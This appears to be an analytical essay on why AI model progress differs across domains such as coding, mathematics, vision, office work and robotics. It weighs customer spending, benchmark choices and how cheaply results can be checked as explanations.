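The number of tests grew most for programming and tool use, as the economic account predicts. But companies also adopted seven new tests of images and video, and visual perception still fell further behind mathematics. These counts measure attention imperfectly, because companies replace a test once their models have nearly solved it. Fast progress in a domain can therefore lead to new tests, as well as result from companies' attention to that domain.

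*Unsteady Metrics and Benchmarking Cultures of AI Model Builders* (Baack, Buschek and Bohacek, 2026) covers 139 model releases by 11 developers in 2025. Ten of the 15 most popular benchmarks included mathematics, and four of those tested nothing else. Only three of the 15 tested coding. Mathematics was therefore far more prominent in announcements than its market would justify, perhaps because benchmark makers often use it to represent general reasoning.

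The selection of benchmarks kept changing in 2026. *Benchmark-Based Comparative Assessment of Publicly Benchmarked Indian Foundation Models* notes that the makers of GPT-5.6 and Claude Opus 5 had dropped MMLU and MATH-500, a set of contest problems. Recent announcements favoured harder tests such as Humanity's Last Exam and the newer ARC-AGI benchmarks.

### Claude's uneven profile

Epoch AI's *Claude overperforms at software engineering and underperforms at math* (2026) compares Claude models' scores in each domain with their general scores. Most generations did better at software engineering than their general scores predicted, and worse at mathematics. The mathematics gap may be closing. Claude Opus 4.6 and 4.7 scored within one point of their general scores in mathematics, a gap of less than a month's progress at the recent pace of reasoning models.

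Differences like this are better evidence about priorities than a trend that all companies share. Suppose two companies' models have the same general score and both improved greatly at coding last year, but one is better at coding and the other at mathematics. Both companies could use easy automatic checks and the large supply of code on the web, so these could explain the shared improvement but not the difference between the models. That difference more likely comes from something that differs between the companies, such as the tasks they bought or the people they hired.

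Anthropic's profile is consistent with its dependence on coding customers, but this doesn't prove that customers determined the company's priorities, since it might have started with more expertise in coding. That dependence also can't explain why coding advanced faster than visual perception at every leading company.

*The Growing Pains of Frontier Models* (Amin, 2026) found that a company's relative emphasis on coding and science can change quickly. Amin compared coding scores on SWE-bench with science scores on GPQA Diamond for 34 models from ten companies. Models that did well on one usually did well on the other (correlation 0.72). Three times, an Anthropic release scored unusually high in coding relative to science, and each time the imbalance disappeared within one release. Amin attributes such swings to the later stages of training, which a company can adjust from one model to the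 next. But giving a model more computation per answer shifted the measured imbalance by 7.8 percentage points, so some of the swings may come from test settings.

### Where the economic account fails

Writing and advice seem to contradict the account. People constantly use chatbots for both, yet OpenAI's general models barely improved on HealthBench Professional between August 2025 and March 2026. The contradiction is weaker if spending affects progress more than use does, since most users who don't code pay little. Spending may also explain the rapid gains on GDPval, because businesses pay for the kind of work it tests.

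Mathematics advanced fastest in 2026, even though few customers will pay for a proof of an olympiad problem and Barber and Denain heard that practice on mathematics transfers less well to other abilities. Prestige may have attracted some investment, but the low cost of making and checking problems is probably more important, because it lets a company train on them heavily without a large market.

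Driving and robotics show that spending does not always produce rapid progress. Wing notes that Scale AI's early revenue came overwhelmingly from developers of self-driving cars, including Tesla, Uber and Google. These companies were signing large data contracts by 2018, yet Tesla's system was still improving slowly in METR's 2025 comparison. Robots remain furthest behind, although their makers pay for human demonstrations. Companies can buy more data in these domains, but each physical trial remains slow.

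### Whether spending or progress came first

The founder of one environment company told Barber and Denain that laboratories concentrate on "what's valuable and what is quantifiable". Companies also invest where models are already improving, because a model needs some successes to learn from. Buyers want tasks that a model can already solve occasionally, often at least 2% to 3% of the time. A model that solves a task 2% of the time has a 73% chance of solving it at least once in 64 attempts.

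Coding fits this pattern. Models could solve a third of the problems in SWE-bench Verified by August 2024, six months before Anthropic released a preview of Claude Code. Anthropic's half-year revenue then rose from $1.2 billion in early 2025 to $16.3 billion in early 2026. Early progress made the product worth buying, and the revenue could then pay for more training.

Office work is a rough test of whether spending can speed up a lagging domain. Companies were buying more office tasks by early 2026, and demand was growing too. *Claude Opus 5.5 cuts cost per task 40%, Anthropic IPO filing says* (Rijo, 2026) reports that Cowork, Anthropic's office-work agent, gained users faster than Claude Code had at the same stage. On OSWorld, the odds of success doubled about every 6.5 months during 2025, then every 3.6 months until August 2026. The timing is only weak evidence that spending helped, because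 a better harness contributed to the 2026 record and the odds had also risen quickly in 2024.

### What more money would do for lagging domains

Investment and ease of checking probably reinforce each other. Money buys tasks and attempts, and it buys more useful attempts when reliable checks are cheaper.

Trial and error takes much longer for robots. DeepSeek's R1-Zero learned from about 5.3 million attempts at problems. A robot that needs four minutes to make a coffee would have to work nonstop for about 40 years to make as many attempts. A thousand robots could do it in about 15 days, so a large enough budget could overcome some of the delay, but the company would have to buy, maintain and supervise the robots.

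Visual perception should improve sooner with more spending, because programs can generate practice pictures with known answers, and Qwen's large gain on BabyVision did not need a larger model. The gap in counting and line tracing would probably narrow first. In fiction and original research, graders need to improve before more attempts would help much.

It is uncertain how far such gains would spread. Epoch AI suggests that heavy spending on specialised data may be stronger evidence that different abilities need separate work than Claude's profile is. If they do need separate work, a domain with few paying customers and no easy way to check results could stay behind for years while general scores rise. But companies might buy specialised tasks even if skills transfer well, because direct practice works faster. A better test would be to train two copies of the same model with equal budgets,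 one on visual tasks and the other on code, and compare how much each improves at perception.
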